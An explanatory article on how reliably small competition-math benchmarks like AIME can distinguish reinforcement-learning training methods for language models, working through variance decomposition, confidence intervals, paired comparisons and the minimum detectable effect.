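# Judging Reinforcement-Learning Methods by Small Competition-Math Benchmarks

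## Contest problems as a test of training methods

Developers of large language models teach them to reason partly through reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes whatever led to correct answers more likely. Researchers publish new variants of this procedure every month. They usually support a new variant with a table showing that a model trained with it scores a few points higher than the same model trained with an older one. The test is very often a school mathematics contest with 30 problems, where a few points means one or two problems.

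### The benchmarks

The most frequently used contest is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), open to US high-school students who finish in the top 5% on an earlier exam, the AMC 12. Each AIME exam has 15 questions of increasing difficulty, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The median contestant gets between four and six right, according to *AIME* (2026), a benchmark page by Vals AI, a company that tests language models. The organisers set two exams a year, which AI researchers combine into one 30-problem benchmark named after the year.

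Papers rarely report AIME results alone. AMC 2023 comes from the easier contest that students take to qualify for AIME, and it is used in two versions of different lengths. The Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT) is harder than AIME for most models. Its February and November 2025 editions have 30 problems each (*On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer*, 2026), and its February 2026 edition has 33 (Zhong, Zheng and colleagues, *USA*, 2026). Results tables usually also include three larger sets: MATH-500, a sample from an older collection of competition problems; Minerva Math, a set of quantitative science questions; and OlympiadBench, a set of olympiad problems.

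| Benchmark | Problems | Points per problem |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 2025 or 2026 | 30 each | 3.3 |
| HMMT, one edition | 30 to 33 | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 or 83, depending on the version | 2.5 or 1.2 |
| Minerva Math | 272 | 0.37 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 0.20 |
| OlympiadBench | about 675 | 0.15 |

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* that a single question moves a score on AIME 2024 or the 40-problem AMC by 2.5 to 3.3 points. Papers also tend to report an average that weights every benchmark equally, whatever its length, so one AIME problem counts more than twenty times as much as one OlympiadBench problem. In an average over six benchmarks with some 1,500 problems in total, the three shortest benchmarks account for half the weight.

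Researchers had sensible reasons for adopting these tests. A program can grade the answers, which for AIME only requires comparing two whole numbers. *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which runs models on new contests soon after they take place, could use a parser to grade final answers, with manual checks of doubtful cases, but needed two human judges for every proof. Contest organisers also vet the problems for originality, and the problems are hard, whereas older sets such as GSM8K (school word problems) no longer separate good models from each other. The tests are also cheap. In the MathArena table, one run of a commercial model on one contest cost between 18 cents and about nine dollars. Sixteen answers to each AIME problem come to 480 responses, which a research group can generate repeatedly during training.

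Balunovic and colleagues note that a model can reach the right number by pattern recognition or brute-force enumeration, which a test of final answers alone cannot detect.

### Saturated at the frontier

AIME is no longer much of a test for the strongest models. GPT-5 averaged 95.0% on AIME 2025 in the MathArena table, compared with 84.4% for the top 1% of human participants. By April 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had reached 98.13% on the combined 2024 and 2025 problems, and Vals AI has since stopped running the benchmark on new models. For AIME 2026, Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, cited MathArena scores of 100% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 99.17% for GPT-5.4. With MathArena's usual four answers per problem, 99.17% means one wrong answer in 120.

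Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, also come close to the maximum score. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) lists GLM 5.2 at 99.2% on AIME 2026, Beam at 97.7% and Inkling at 97.1%. On CritPt, a harder test of research-level physics reasoning, they score 20.9%, 16.3% and 5.4%. The top model's score is almost four times the lowest there, though only about two points separate them on AIME. The MathArena team has retired its competition benchmarks, citing saturation and contamination (test problems turning up in training data). *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović et al., 2026) describes the replacement, a set of tests built from recent research papers.

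Small models still have plenty of room to improve on these contests. Qwen3-4B-Base, a four-billion-parameter model from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family, starts at 10.0% on AIME 2024 and 7.7% on AIME 2025 in *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026). Most academic groups can afford to train only models of roughly this size.

### One step of training

The training methods discussed here use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program can check whether an answer deserves the reward. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* uses a typical rule. The model is prompted to put its final answer in a box, and a response earns 1 if the boxed answer matches the known one and 0 otherwise. The reward does not depend on the reasoning before the box. Training aims to maximise the expected reward over a set of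 training problems.

The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). DeepSeek introduced it in 2024, and it spread after the release of the company's R1 model in early 2025, as Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, recount. At each step the current model writes a group of answers to each of a batch of problems. Suppose it writes eight answers to one problem and two are correct. The mean reward in the group is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each answer then gets an "advantage":

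advantage = (reward of this answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

A correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens (word fragments) in correct answers more probable and those in wrong answers less probable, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule discourages large changes in any token's probability in one update. The cycle repeats hundreds of times, each time with a new batch.

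If all eight answers to a problem are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (Mao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) found that under GRPO, groups with both right and wrong answers typically made up less than half of a batch.

Many of the competing methods change one part of this step. DAPO discards the uniform groups and samples more problems until the batch is full. RLOO compares each answer with the mean of the other answers in its group. Dr. GRPO removes a bias related to answer length. PPO, an older method, trains a second network to predict the expected reward instead of using the group mean. Mao and colleagues refill the batch with useful groups from recent steps. Since the methods share most of their machinery, large differences in their results would be surprising, and a 30-problem test is poor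 at measuring small ones.

### From answers to a score

A model that samples its answers at random may give different answers to the same problem. Pass@1 is the probability that one sampled answer is correct, averaged over the problems in the test. Researchers estimate it by sampling k answers per problem and reporting the share that are correct, which is called avg@k. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of the k answers is correct. Majority vote grades only the most frequent of the k answers to each problem.

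In a hypothetical test, a model answers each of three problems four times. It solves the first problem every time. On the second, it answers 204, 113, 113 and 588, and the correct answer is 204. It gets the third wrong every time.

- Five of the twelve answers are right, so avg@4 is 41.7%.
- Two of the three problems have at least one right answer, so pass@4 is 66.7%.
- The vote on the second problem goes to 113, which leaves only the first problem solved, and majority vote scores 33.3%.

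With only one of those answers per problem, the score would have been 33.3% or 66.7%, depending on which answer the model happened to give to the second problem.

Avg@k and pass@k can rank methods differently. In *MGE-PO* (2026), DAPO scores higher than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model when measured by avg@32 over four benchmarks (35.3% to 33.7%), but lower by pass@32 (59.2% to 60.1%). A paper can defend either measure, since pass@k favours a model that tries varied approaches and avg@k favours one that is dependable, but readers should know which measure a paper is using when it calls a method better.

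### How researchers still use the contests

The strongest models have saturated these tests, but in autumn 2026 researchers were still using the same few to compare new training methods on smaller models. In *Advantage Matching*, Do, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested their method on AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023 and the three larger sets, using models of seven and eight billion parameters, and concluded that it "consistently outperforms existing RL-based approaches".

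In *TGRL*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 14 and 32 billion parameters with five established algorithms and their own, which mixes answers sampled more and less randomly. Their method had the highest avg@16 over six benchmarks, beating the runner-up, DAPO, by 69.4% to 68.0% on the smaller model and 70.2% to 68.6% on the larger. Aware that AIME is short, they repeated the AIME and AMC evaluations with five random seeds, but only for their own method and GRPO, not for DAPO, which trailed by only 0.4 points on AIME 2025 at the larger size.

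The results of Gong and colleagues are more revealing because their table happens to include a kind of control. They proposed a rule for choosing the group size in GRPO during training and compared it with fixed sizes on Qwen3-8B. Their rule averaged 45.1% over ten benchmarks, and the best fixed size, 64, averaged 44.5%. On AIME 2024, fixed groups of 16, 32 and 64 scored 40.2%, 32.1% and 40.0%. Their theory predicts that the error of each update is smallest at one group size and grows on either side of it, so group size does not easily explain why 32 did worse than both 16 and 64. Bad luck in sampling answers also seems unlikely, since size 32 scored below both neighbours on nine of the ten benchmarks. It is more likely that this one training run went badly. Its ten-benchmark average was about three points below its neighbours, more than four times the new rule's 0.6-point lead over size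 64.

Some reported differences are very small. *ReAPO* (2026) compares its method with GRPO on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, giving GRPO twice the usual group size. The two tie at an average of 22.1% under one response-length limit, and the new method leads 23.4% to 22.8% under the other. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) reports a majority-vote score of 30.0% on AIME 2024, which GRPO does not reach even with 128 samples per problem. The paper notes that this gap is one problem.

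The training can still improve a model. Mao and colleagues applied nine RLVR methods to a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model (a small Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions). The starting model scored 19.2% on AIME 2025, and the nine trained models scored between 25.6% and 29.9%. Even the worst method gained 6.4 points over the starting model, more than the 4.3 points between the worst method and the best. Showing that one algorithm is better than another is much harder than showing that reinforcement learning helped this model, but papers often use the same table to support both claims.

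### The chain from recipe to claim

The second claim rests on a chain of steps, and each has its own way of going wrong.

1. A recipe gives a training run. Run again with another random seed, the same recipe gives a different model, an old source of trouble in reinforcement learning.
2. A run gives checkpoints, the saved copies of the model. Whoever picks the copy with the best test score picks some luck along with it.
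3. A checkpoint gives sampled answers. These shift with the temperature (how random the sampling is), the token limit, the prompt and even the hardware.
4. The answers give a score. The grader may misread some of them, thirty problems are a small sample of all such problems, and the model may have seen these ones before.
5. A higher score becomes "this algorithm is better". The baseline may have had worse settings, or the gain may come from something that any algorithm would have brought out.

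Sampling more answers per problem, the most common precaution, addresses only part of the uncertainty in a benchmark score. Going from one answer to 64 gives a much better estimate of how one checkpoint performs on thirty particular problems under one set of settings, but it doesn't show how a second training run would have turned out or how the model would do on thirty other problems.

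## How uncertain a single score on thirty problems is

A model that scores 30% on AIME 2024 may have been lucky in the answers it sampled, the problems it was given, or both. Running the test again shows how much the score varies with the sampled answers, but not how much it would vary with different problems.

The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. As a rule of thumb, the range from two standard errors below the score to two above it contains the true value about 95% of the time. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply such methods to tests of language models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) builds on it by measuring each source of error separately on real benchmarks.

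### Two parts of the variance

Wang writes A(x, ε) for the result of model A on problem x, where ε stands for the random choices that go into generating one answer. The result is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of this result, over both problems and answers, splits in two by a standard identity called the law of total variance:

Var[A] = Var over x of (E over ε of A) + E over x of (Var over ε of A)

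In the first term, the expected result on one problem is the model's chance p of solving it. This term, the problem-selection variance (Wang's "data variance"), measures how much p differs from problem to problem, so it is large when the model almost always solves some problems and almost never solves others. The second term, the answer-sampling variance (Wang's "prediction variance"), is the average of p(1 − p) over all problems. For a single problem, p(1 − p) is zero if the model always or never solves it and reaches its maximum of 0.25 if the model solves it half the time.

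A benchmark score averages over N problems with k answers each, which gives:

(standard error)² = problem-selection variance / N + answer-sampling variance / (N × k)

The number of answers, k, appears only in the answer-sampling term, so more answers can shrink that term almost to nothing but don't change the other term. Reducing both terms requires more problems.

### A worked example

Suppose a model solves six of the thirty problems 90% of the time, six half the time, and each of the other eighteen once in thirty attempts. Its true average is 30%.

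| Problems | Chance of solving, p | (p − 0.30)² | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 90% | 0.360 | 0.090 |
| 6 | 50% | 0.040 | 0.250 |
| 18 | 3.3% | 0.071 | 0.032 |
| Average over all 30 | 30% | 0.123 | 0.087 |

With one answer per problem, the answer-sampling error is √(0.087/30), or 5.4 percentage points. The problem-selection error is √(0.123/30), or 6.4 points. Errors of this kind combine as squares, so the total is 8.4 points rather than 11.8. More answers change the picture as follows:

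| Answers per problem | Answer-sampling error | Problem-selection error | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 | 6.4 | 8.4 |
| 4 | 2.7 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| 16 | 1.3 | 6.4 | 6.5 |
| 64 | 0.7 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

The first few repeats are worthwhile, but going from 16 answers per problem to 64 quadruples the sampling and lowers the total standard error by about a tenth of a point. Sampling 64 answers to each of thirty problems takes 1,920 answers, and using them on 1,920 different problems of the same mix, one each, would lower the standard error to about 1.0 point. With 64 answers per problem, getting to 1.0 point would take about 1,240 problems, more than forty years' worth of AIME.

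The two variances in the example add up to 0.21, which is 0.30 × 0.70. For right-or-wrong results the sum is always m(1 − m), where m is the average score, because the average of p² is added in one term and subtracted in the other. So the score alone fixes the total error of a single run, but not how that error divides between problem selection and run-to-run variation. A model that always solves nine problems and never the other twenty-one scores 30% in every run, and its problem-selection error is the full 8.4 points. A model with a 30% chance on every problem has no problem-selection error, but its score varies by 8.4 points from run to run. Repeating the test would make the first model's score look more reliable, even though it is the worse guide to performance on other problems.

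Sampling temperature can change how much of the variance comes from problem selection and how much from answer sampling. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang compared pairs of models and found that most of the noise came from problem selection at a temperature of 0.2 and from answer sampling at 0.8, while the total stayed about the same.

In practice nobody knows the true values of p, but the total error is easy to estimate. The estimate is the standard deviation of the thirty problems' average scores, divided by √30. This method treats the average over k answers as the result for each problem, as Miller does, and includes any answer-sampling noise left at that k.

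The common way to estimate the answer-sampling part alone is to run the whole test several times and take the standard deviation of the overall scores. Wang shows that this wastes most of the information because it reduces each run to one number. A better method is to compute the variance of the answers to each problem, average these variances over the problems, and divide by N. In a simulation with 100 problems and five answers to each, the variance of the common estimate was about 500 times that of the better one.

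### What repeated runs show

The best-known measurements for contest mathematics come from Hochlehnert and colleagues, who ran nine models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters 20 times each on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. Only the random seed for generating answers changed between runs, so the differences come from sampling answers, not from retraining. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 percentage points.

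The upper end of that range is too high for a standard deviation on AIME. If a model answers thirty problems independently, the standard deviation can be at most √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points, and only if the model has an even chance of solving each problem. The 15 points are probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs, described in the paper's figure caption as variation of "upto 15%". The paper's later results table, based on ten runs per model, fits the theory better. Most of its standard deviations on AIME are between 2 and 7 points, and the largest is 8.9. The 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, which averages 28.7% on AIME 2024, has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, close to the 5.4 in the worked example.

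Microsoft ran its Phi-4-reasoning models and several competitors 50 times each on AIME 2025, at a fixed temperature for each model. Average scores ranged from about 50% to over 80%, and each model's scores had a standard deviation of between 4 and 7 points across runs.

These figures can also be used to estimate the error from problem selection, which repeated runs on the same problems can't measure. The score determines the total error of a single run. Subtracting the square of the measured answer-sampling error from the square of the total error gives the square of the problem-selection error.

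| Model | Test | Average score | Standard deviation between runs | Implied problem-selection error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 28.7% | 4.8 | 6.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | 52.3% | 6.3 | 6.6 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | AIME 2025 | 51.5% | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | AIME 2025 | 63.1% | 6.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2025 | 70.4% | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | AIME 2025 | 78.0% | 4.6 | 6.0 |

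The last column hardly changes, although the models differ greatly in size and ability. The choice of problems in a 30-problem contest usually seems to cause an error of six to seven points, unless the model solves nearly everything or nearly nothing. The individual entries are rough, because a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter of its value.

Microsoft also found that averages over five runs could differ by 5 to 10 points from one set to another. The formula predicts similar differences. With a standard deviation of 5.8 points, an average of five runs has an answer-sampling error of 2.6 points, and two such averages for the same model will differ by more than 7 points about one time in twenty. The single-run ranges that Microsoft plotted, 30% to 70% for R1-Distill-Llama-70B and 70% to 100% for o3-mini, are wider than expected. Fifty runs with a standard deviation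 of 5.8 points would normally span about 26 points, not 40. The ranges come from smoothed curves, which stretch the tails, so the standard deviations are a better guide to the spread between runs.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on small benchmarks, after finding that the average was very unstable with one run, still unstable with two, and much steadier by ten. This is sound advice for reducing answer-sampling noise, which ten runs cut by a factor of about three, to 1.5 points for the small R1-Distill model. Readers need to know which number a paper puts after the ± sign. In their table, the 4.8 in "28.7 ± 4.8" is the scatter of single runs, and the answer-sampling error of the ten-run average is 1.5 points. Neither number includes the 6.7 points of uncertainty from the choice of problems.

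### Resampling the problems

Some papers report an error estimate that includes the uncertainty from problem selection. *STEPS* (Wang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a training method that combines GRPO with a short phase of self-distillation, computes intervals with the bootstrap. This procedure uses a model's average on each problem, here over 16 answers for AIME. A program draws thirty problems at random from the thirty, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It computes the score on this new set, repeats both steps many times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the scores.

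Before the additional training, Qwen3-8B scored 76.25% on AIME 2024, with an interval from 62.5% to 87.9%, and 67.5% on AIME 2025, with an interval from 54.2% to 80.4%. Both intervals are about 26 points wide, which corresponds to standard errors of 6.5 and 6.7 points. These are almost exactly the standard errors one would expect from the table of repeated runs, even though the method is quite different. On MATH-500 the same model scored 96.8%, with an interval only 2.5 points wide, partly because the benchmark has 500 problems and partly because scores so close to 100% have little room to vary.

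The paper also gives an average over five benchmarks, 78.95%, with an interval from 75.0% to 82.9%. Averaging narrows the interval, but by less than the total number of problems would suggest. Based on the separate intervals, the two AIME tests, with sixty problems between them, contribute nearly nine-tenths of the average's variance, because their scores are much noisier than the other three and each still counts for a fifth of the average.

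The paper does not treat differences in a single AIME column as significant by themselves, because AIME has only thirty problems. Testing whether two models differ takes a separate calculation from estimating the uncertainty of one score, since both models answer the same problems and much of the error from the choice of problems can cancel.

### Which quantity the score estimates

The error from the choice of problems matters only when a score is used to estimate how good a model is at problems like those on AIME 2024. The thirty problems are then a sample, and the error of six or seven points remains however many times the model answers each one. For measuring how well the model does on AIME 2024 itself, the thirty problems are the whole population, so choosing them adds no error, and 64 answers per problem give the score to within about a point.

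Wang accepts the narrower question only in special cases, such as a driving theory test with a published list of questions, where the aim is to learn exactly those questions, or a famous open problem, whose solution matters in itself. Wang argues that for most benchmarks people care about the underlying ability, so error bars that cover only answer-sampling noise are incorrect. Wang makes this criticism of Terminal-Bench, which tests agents working at a computer's command line and has fewer than 100 tasks.

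The argument is compelling for research on training methods, because a claim that an algorithm improves mathematical reasoning is a claim about problems outside the test. The answers to AIME 2024 are public, so a model that could solve only those thirty problems would be of no use.

Practice is inconsistent, sometimes within one paper. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective On-Policy Distillation*, Jang, Campos and Qi (2026) tested models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and HMMT February 2025, with 50 answers to each of the 90 problems. They write in their method description that repeated answers create no additional independent problems, so their uncertainty estimates treat problems as the basic unit. Their results table, however, reports standard errors computed across five repetitions of the whole test suite. The starting model scores 71.1% with an error of 0.27 points, and the errors for all models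 lie between about 0.1 and 0.7. Errors that small can only reflect answer-sampling noise. If the variance splits between problem selection and answer sampling as it does for the models above, the problem-selection error on 90 problems is three to four points, more than ten times the printed figure. The 0.27 is correct as a measure of answer-sampling noise, but a reader who has just read the method description will assume it also covers the choice of problems.

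Small tests may also deserve more trust when the problems are very hard. A guess at an AIME answer succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, so a correct answer is stronger evidence than a correct choice among four options. At the extreme, solving a single open problem is impressive. Wang replies that this argument works only while success is very unlikely. Once models solve some of the problems and fail others, the results vary as they do on any other test, and the usual statistics apply. A grader also records only whether the answer is right, even after thousands of words of reasoning, while a human examiner learns more from a few hard problems by reading how the candidate solved them.

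A more awkward objection is that the formula treats the thirty problems as independent random draws from an imaginary population, while the people who set AIME deliberately arrange each exam from easy to hard. If every year had exactly six easy, six middling and eighteen very hard problems for the model in the worked example, its score would not depend on the year, and the 6.4 points of uncertainty would not exist.

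In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found a mild version of this on MATH-500. When each sample of problems had the same mix of subjects and difficulty levels, ordinary 95% intervals contained the target score 99% of the time, so they were wider than necessary. Something similar may hold for AIME, but the exams are clearly not interchangeable. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the 7-billion-parameter R1-Distill model scored 52.3% on AIME 2024 and 39.0% on AIME 2025, while the Qwen2.5-Math-7B base model scored 20.7% and 8.7%. Microsoft tested its models on contests going back to 1983 and found large differences between years, with most models doing much worse on 1994 and 2025 than on other years. Some of this may come from older problems in the training data, but if each year's score has a problem-selection error of six or seven points, the difference between two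 years has a standard error of about nine, so differences of 12 or 13 points are not surprising.

Problems can also be too alike, which makes the ordinary standard error too small. Qiu showed this with GSM-Symbolic, a set of school word problems built from templates with many variants each. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points between random draws. When the 100 problems were ten variants from each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Ordinary 95% intervals stayed about as wide, so the share of them that contained the target fell from 99% to 51%.

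The standard correction, called the design effect, multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of problems from each source and ρ is the correlation between results on problems from the same source. For the GSM-Symbolic templates, ρ was about 0.74. AIME problems are all different, so a single exam doesn't need such a large correction. The correction may matter, though, for papers that pool AIME 2024 and 2025 into one test of sixty problems. Suppose the year accounts for 3.4% of the variance in results, the typical share that Qiu found for code repositories in SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. With 30 problems per year, the variance roughly doubles, and the sixty problems give about as much information as thirty independent ones. Two years of results are too few to estimate ρ reliably.

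Qiu defined the target in advance as the score over a whole pool of problems. Contest benchmarks have no such pool, so six or seven points is a rough estimate of how far a score might move on comparable problems. It is still a much better estimate than zero, which is implied by reporting only the variation between runs.

### Intervals that work with thirty problems

A standard error becomes an interval through the central limit theorem, according to which averages of many independent results follow a bell-shaped normal distribution. For one answer per problem, the usual 95% interval is:

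score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / N)

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested this formula on simulated benchmarks whose true accuracy they knew. They drew 100 accuracies evenly between 0 and 1, and for each one generated 200 sets of results at each of four benchmark sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 problems). They counted how often each type of interval contained the true accuracy. Nominal 95% normal intervals did so only 92.5% of the time with 100 problems, and less often with fewer.

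The formula is least reliable near 0% and 100%. It estimates the spread from the observed score, so a model that gets all thirty problems right receives an interval of zero width. A model with a true accuracy of 95% on every problem will get all thirty right in 21% of runs. Mostly for that reason, its nominal 95% interval contains the true value only about 78% of the time. For a score of 29 out of 30, the formula gives an upper limit of 103%.

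Two replacements are almost as simple. The Wilson interval asks, for each possible true accuracy, whether the observed score would lie within 1.96 standard errors of it, using the standard error that belongs to that accuracy and not to the observed score. The accuracies that pass form the interval. With z = 1.96 and s for the score, its limits are:

[s + z²/(2N) ± z × √(s(1 − s)/N + z²/(4N²))] / (1 + z²/N)

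The Bayesian alternative starts by treating every accuracy between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After S right answers out of N, the updated distribution is a Beta distribution with parameters 1 + S and 1 + N − S, and the interval is its middle 95%. Both are a line or two of code in SciPy, a standard Python library. For thirty problems they give nearly the same results:

| Right out of 30 | Normal interval | Wilson interval | Bayesian interval |
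|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 13.6% to 46.4% | 16.7% to 47.9% | 16.7% to 48.0% |
| 29 | 90.2% to 103.1% | 83.3% to 99.4% | 83.3% to 99.2% |
| 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% | 88.8% to 99.9% |

The choice of formula hardly matters in the middle of the scale, where all three intervals for nine right answers are more than 30 points wide and no formula will change that. It matters a good deal near the top, since a perfect score on AIME is compatible with a true accuracy below 90%.

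Wang considers the normal interval adequate above about 100 problems, while Bowyer and colleagues advise against it below a few hundred, so thirty problems are too few by either standard. Bowyer and colleagues deliberately name no exact threshold because the alternatives take no more effort and are no worse on large tests, which leaves little reason to work out when the normal interval becomes safe.

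When a score comes from several answers per problem, it is better to treat each problem as a cluster of related results. Sixty-four answers to each of thirty problems make 1,920 results, but the 64 answers to one problem are as closely related as 64 variants of one template. For a score of 30%, putting N = 1,920 into one of these formulas gives an interval of about ±2 points, while the worked example implies about ±12.6 points. Bowyer and colleagues tested a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own accuracy, scattered around an overall average. Among the methods they compared on clustered data, it was the only one with the right coverage at every sample size.

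The bootstrap over problems, as in *STEPS*, also handles repeated answers correctly and is easier to explain. But Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals are too narrow on small tests, much like the normal interval. It resamples only the thirty problems in the test, so if the test has no problem of some difficult type, none of the resampled tests will either.

With only a published score, a reader can calculate a cautious interval from the Wilson formula with N = 30, regardless of how many answers were sampled per problem. The interval will usually be somewhat too wide, because it allows for the answer-sampling noise of a single run. For Qwen3-8B's score of 76.25% on AIME 2024, the formula gives 58.6% to 87.9%, compared with 62.5% to 87.9% from the bootstrap.

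## How large a difference between two models must be to detect it

The difference between two models' scores on AIME 2024 is more reliable than either score by itself, because both models answer the same thirty problems and a hard exam lowers both scores. So if the models score 30% and 33%, it may still be possible to tell which is better, even though each score has a standard error of six or seven points.

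### Comparing problem by problem

A paired comparison subtracts one model's result from the other's on each problem and averages the thirty differences. The variance of the difference on one problem is:

Var[A − B] = Var[A] + Var[B] − 2Cov[A, B]

The covariance, Cov[A, B], measures how much the two models tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. If they were tested on different problems, it would be zero and the two variances would add up. On the same test it is usually positive, because the same problems are hard for most models, which makes the difference less noisy. The standard deviation of the thirty differences, divided by √30, already accounts for the covariance, so there is no need to calculate it separately.

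Pairing removes only the noise that the two models share. The words one model happens to sample have no bearing on the words the other samples, so, as Miller shows, the covariance comes entirely from the models' chances of solving each problem. With k answers per problem from each model, and p for a model's chance of solving a problem, the formula becomes:

(standard error of the difference)² = [Var(p of A − p of B) + (answer-sampling variance of A + answer-sampling variance of B) / k] / N

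Model A from the earlier worked example averages 30% and has an answer-sampling variance of 0.087. Suppose model B has the same overall mix of easy and hard problems, but the differences between the two models' chances on individual problems have a standard deviation of 0.15. The choice of problems then causes an error of 9.0 points in the difference between their scores if they take different exams, and 2.7 points if they take the same exam. If each model answers each problem once, answer sampling causes an error of 7.6 points in both cases.

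Sampling more answers per problem helps much more when comparing two models than when measuring a single model's score. This is because most of the error from the choice of problems cancels in the comparison, leaving answer sampling as the main source of noise, which more answers can reduce.

Wang found the same pattern on real benchmarks. For pairs of models on MATH-500, the paired problem-selection error was typically less than half the answer-sampling error. For two training runs that started from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, it was about a sixth. Papers on RLVR usually compare models trained from the same base model, so averaging over several answers per problem should help them a lot.

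Wang illustrates the combined benefit using models that solve about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval. The last column gives the smallest difference with a p-value below 0.05, meaning that if the models were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur less than 5% of the time.

| Comparison on HumanEval | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed for p < 0.05 |
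|---|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer | 6 points | 11 points |
| Unpaired, many answers averaged | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, one answer | 4 | 8 |
| Paired, many answers averaged | 1 to 2 | 2 to 4 |

With 30 problems instead of 164, every figure would be about 2.3 times as large, so even the best design would need a difference of roughly 5 to 9 points between the models to detect it.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that, across 40 pairs of models from a public leaderboard, the unpaired analysis needed a median of 2.15 times as many problems as the paired one, with a range from 1.33 to 5.39. In the worked example, this factor is 2.1 with one answer per problem and nine with 32 answers, because the larger sample leaves little answer-sampling noise to hide the agreement between the models.

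Many papers don't publish results for individual problems, so readers can't do a paired analysis. Wang's rule of thumb for these cases is that, with one answer per problem, the paired standard error of a difference is about the same as the standard error of one score. In the worked example, the rule gives 8.4 points and the full calculation gives 8.1.

### Power and the minimum detectable effect

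An observed difference of 1.96 standard errors is just significant at the usual 5% level. If the real difference is that size, about half of all experiments will miss it, because the observed difference varies around the real one and often falls below the threshold.

Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. A normally distributed estimate has an 80% chance of exceeding a threshold that lies 0.84 standard errors below its centre. The real difference must therefore be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. This is the minimum detectable effect. For the worked example it comes to:

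| Answers per problem | Models tested on different exams | Models tested on the same exam |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.1 points | 22.7 points |
| 4 | 27.5 | 13.2 |
| 16 | 25.9 | 9.4 |
| 32 | 25.6 | 8.6 |
| 64 | 25.5 | 8.1 |
| Unlimited | 25.3 | 7.7 |

A test with 30 problems and one answer per problem can reliably detect only differences of at least about 23 points, or seven problems. Comparing the models problem by problem and sampling 32 answers to each lowers this threshold to 8.6 points, which is still well above the gains of one to three points that papers on new training methods often report. Detecting a 2-point difference with 32 answers per problem would take about 550 problems, or more than 18 years of AIME.

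These numbers assume a standard deviation of 0.15. With 32 answers per problem, the minimum detectable effect would be 4.6 points if the standard deviation were 0.05, and 15.8 points if it were 0.30. Real comparisons can suggest which value is reasonable. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of an RL-trained model's behaviour account for its higher scores, using the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 and sampling 16 answers to each. In one experiment they made the base model begin every response with "Alright", as the RL-trained model does. In another they also substituted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. These substitutions added 5.2 points to the score with "Alright" alone, with a 95% interval from 3.1 to 7.6.

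That interval implies a standard error of about 1.1 points and a standard deviation of about 0.13 for the observed differences on individual problems, including the remaining answer-sampling noise. With thirty problems, the minimum detectable effect would be about 6.4 points, so the worked example slightly overstates the minimum for closely related models.

In the same study, the full effect of reinforcement learning, a rise from 10.0% to 19.3%, is easy to detect on 120 problems. The study couldn't determine whether the substitutions recovered more of that gain on the 2024 and 2025 exams (92.1%) than on the two earlier ones (87.7%), since the interval for the difference runs from −32 to +41 percentage points. The interval is wide because each percentage is a ratio of two noisy differences, and pairing can't reduce the noise because the two sets of exams have no problems in common.

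Miller recommends that new benchmarks have at least 1,000 questions, based on a calculation that detecting a 3-point difference takes 969. The calculation mistakenly uses a variance of 1/9. Its stated assumptions give 1/12, so about 730 questions would be enough. Any single contest has far fewer questions than either number.

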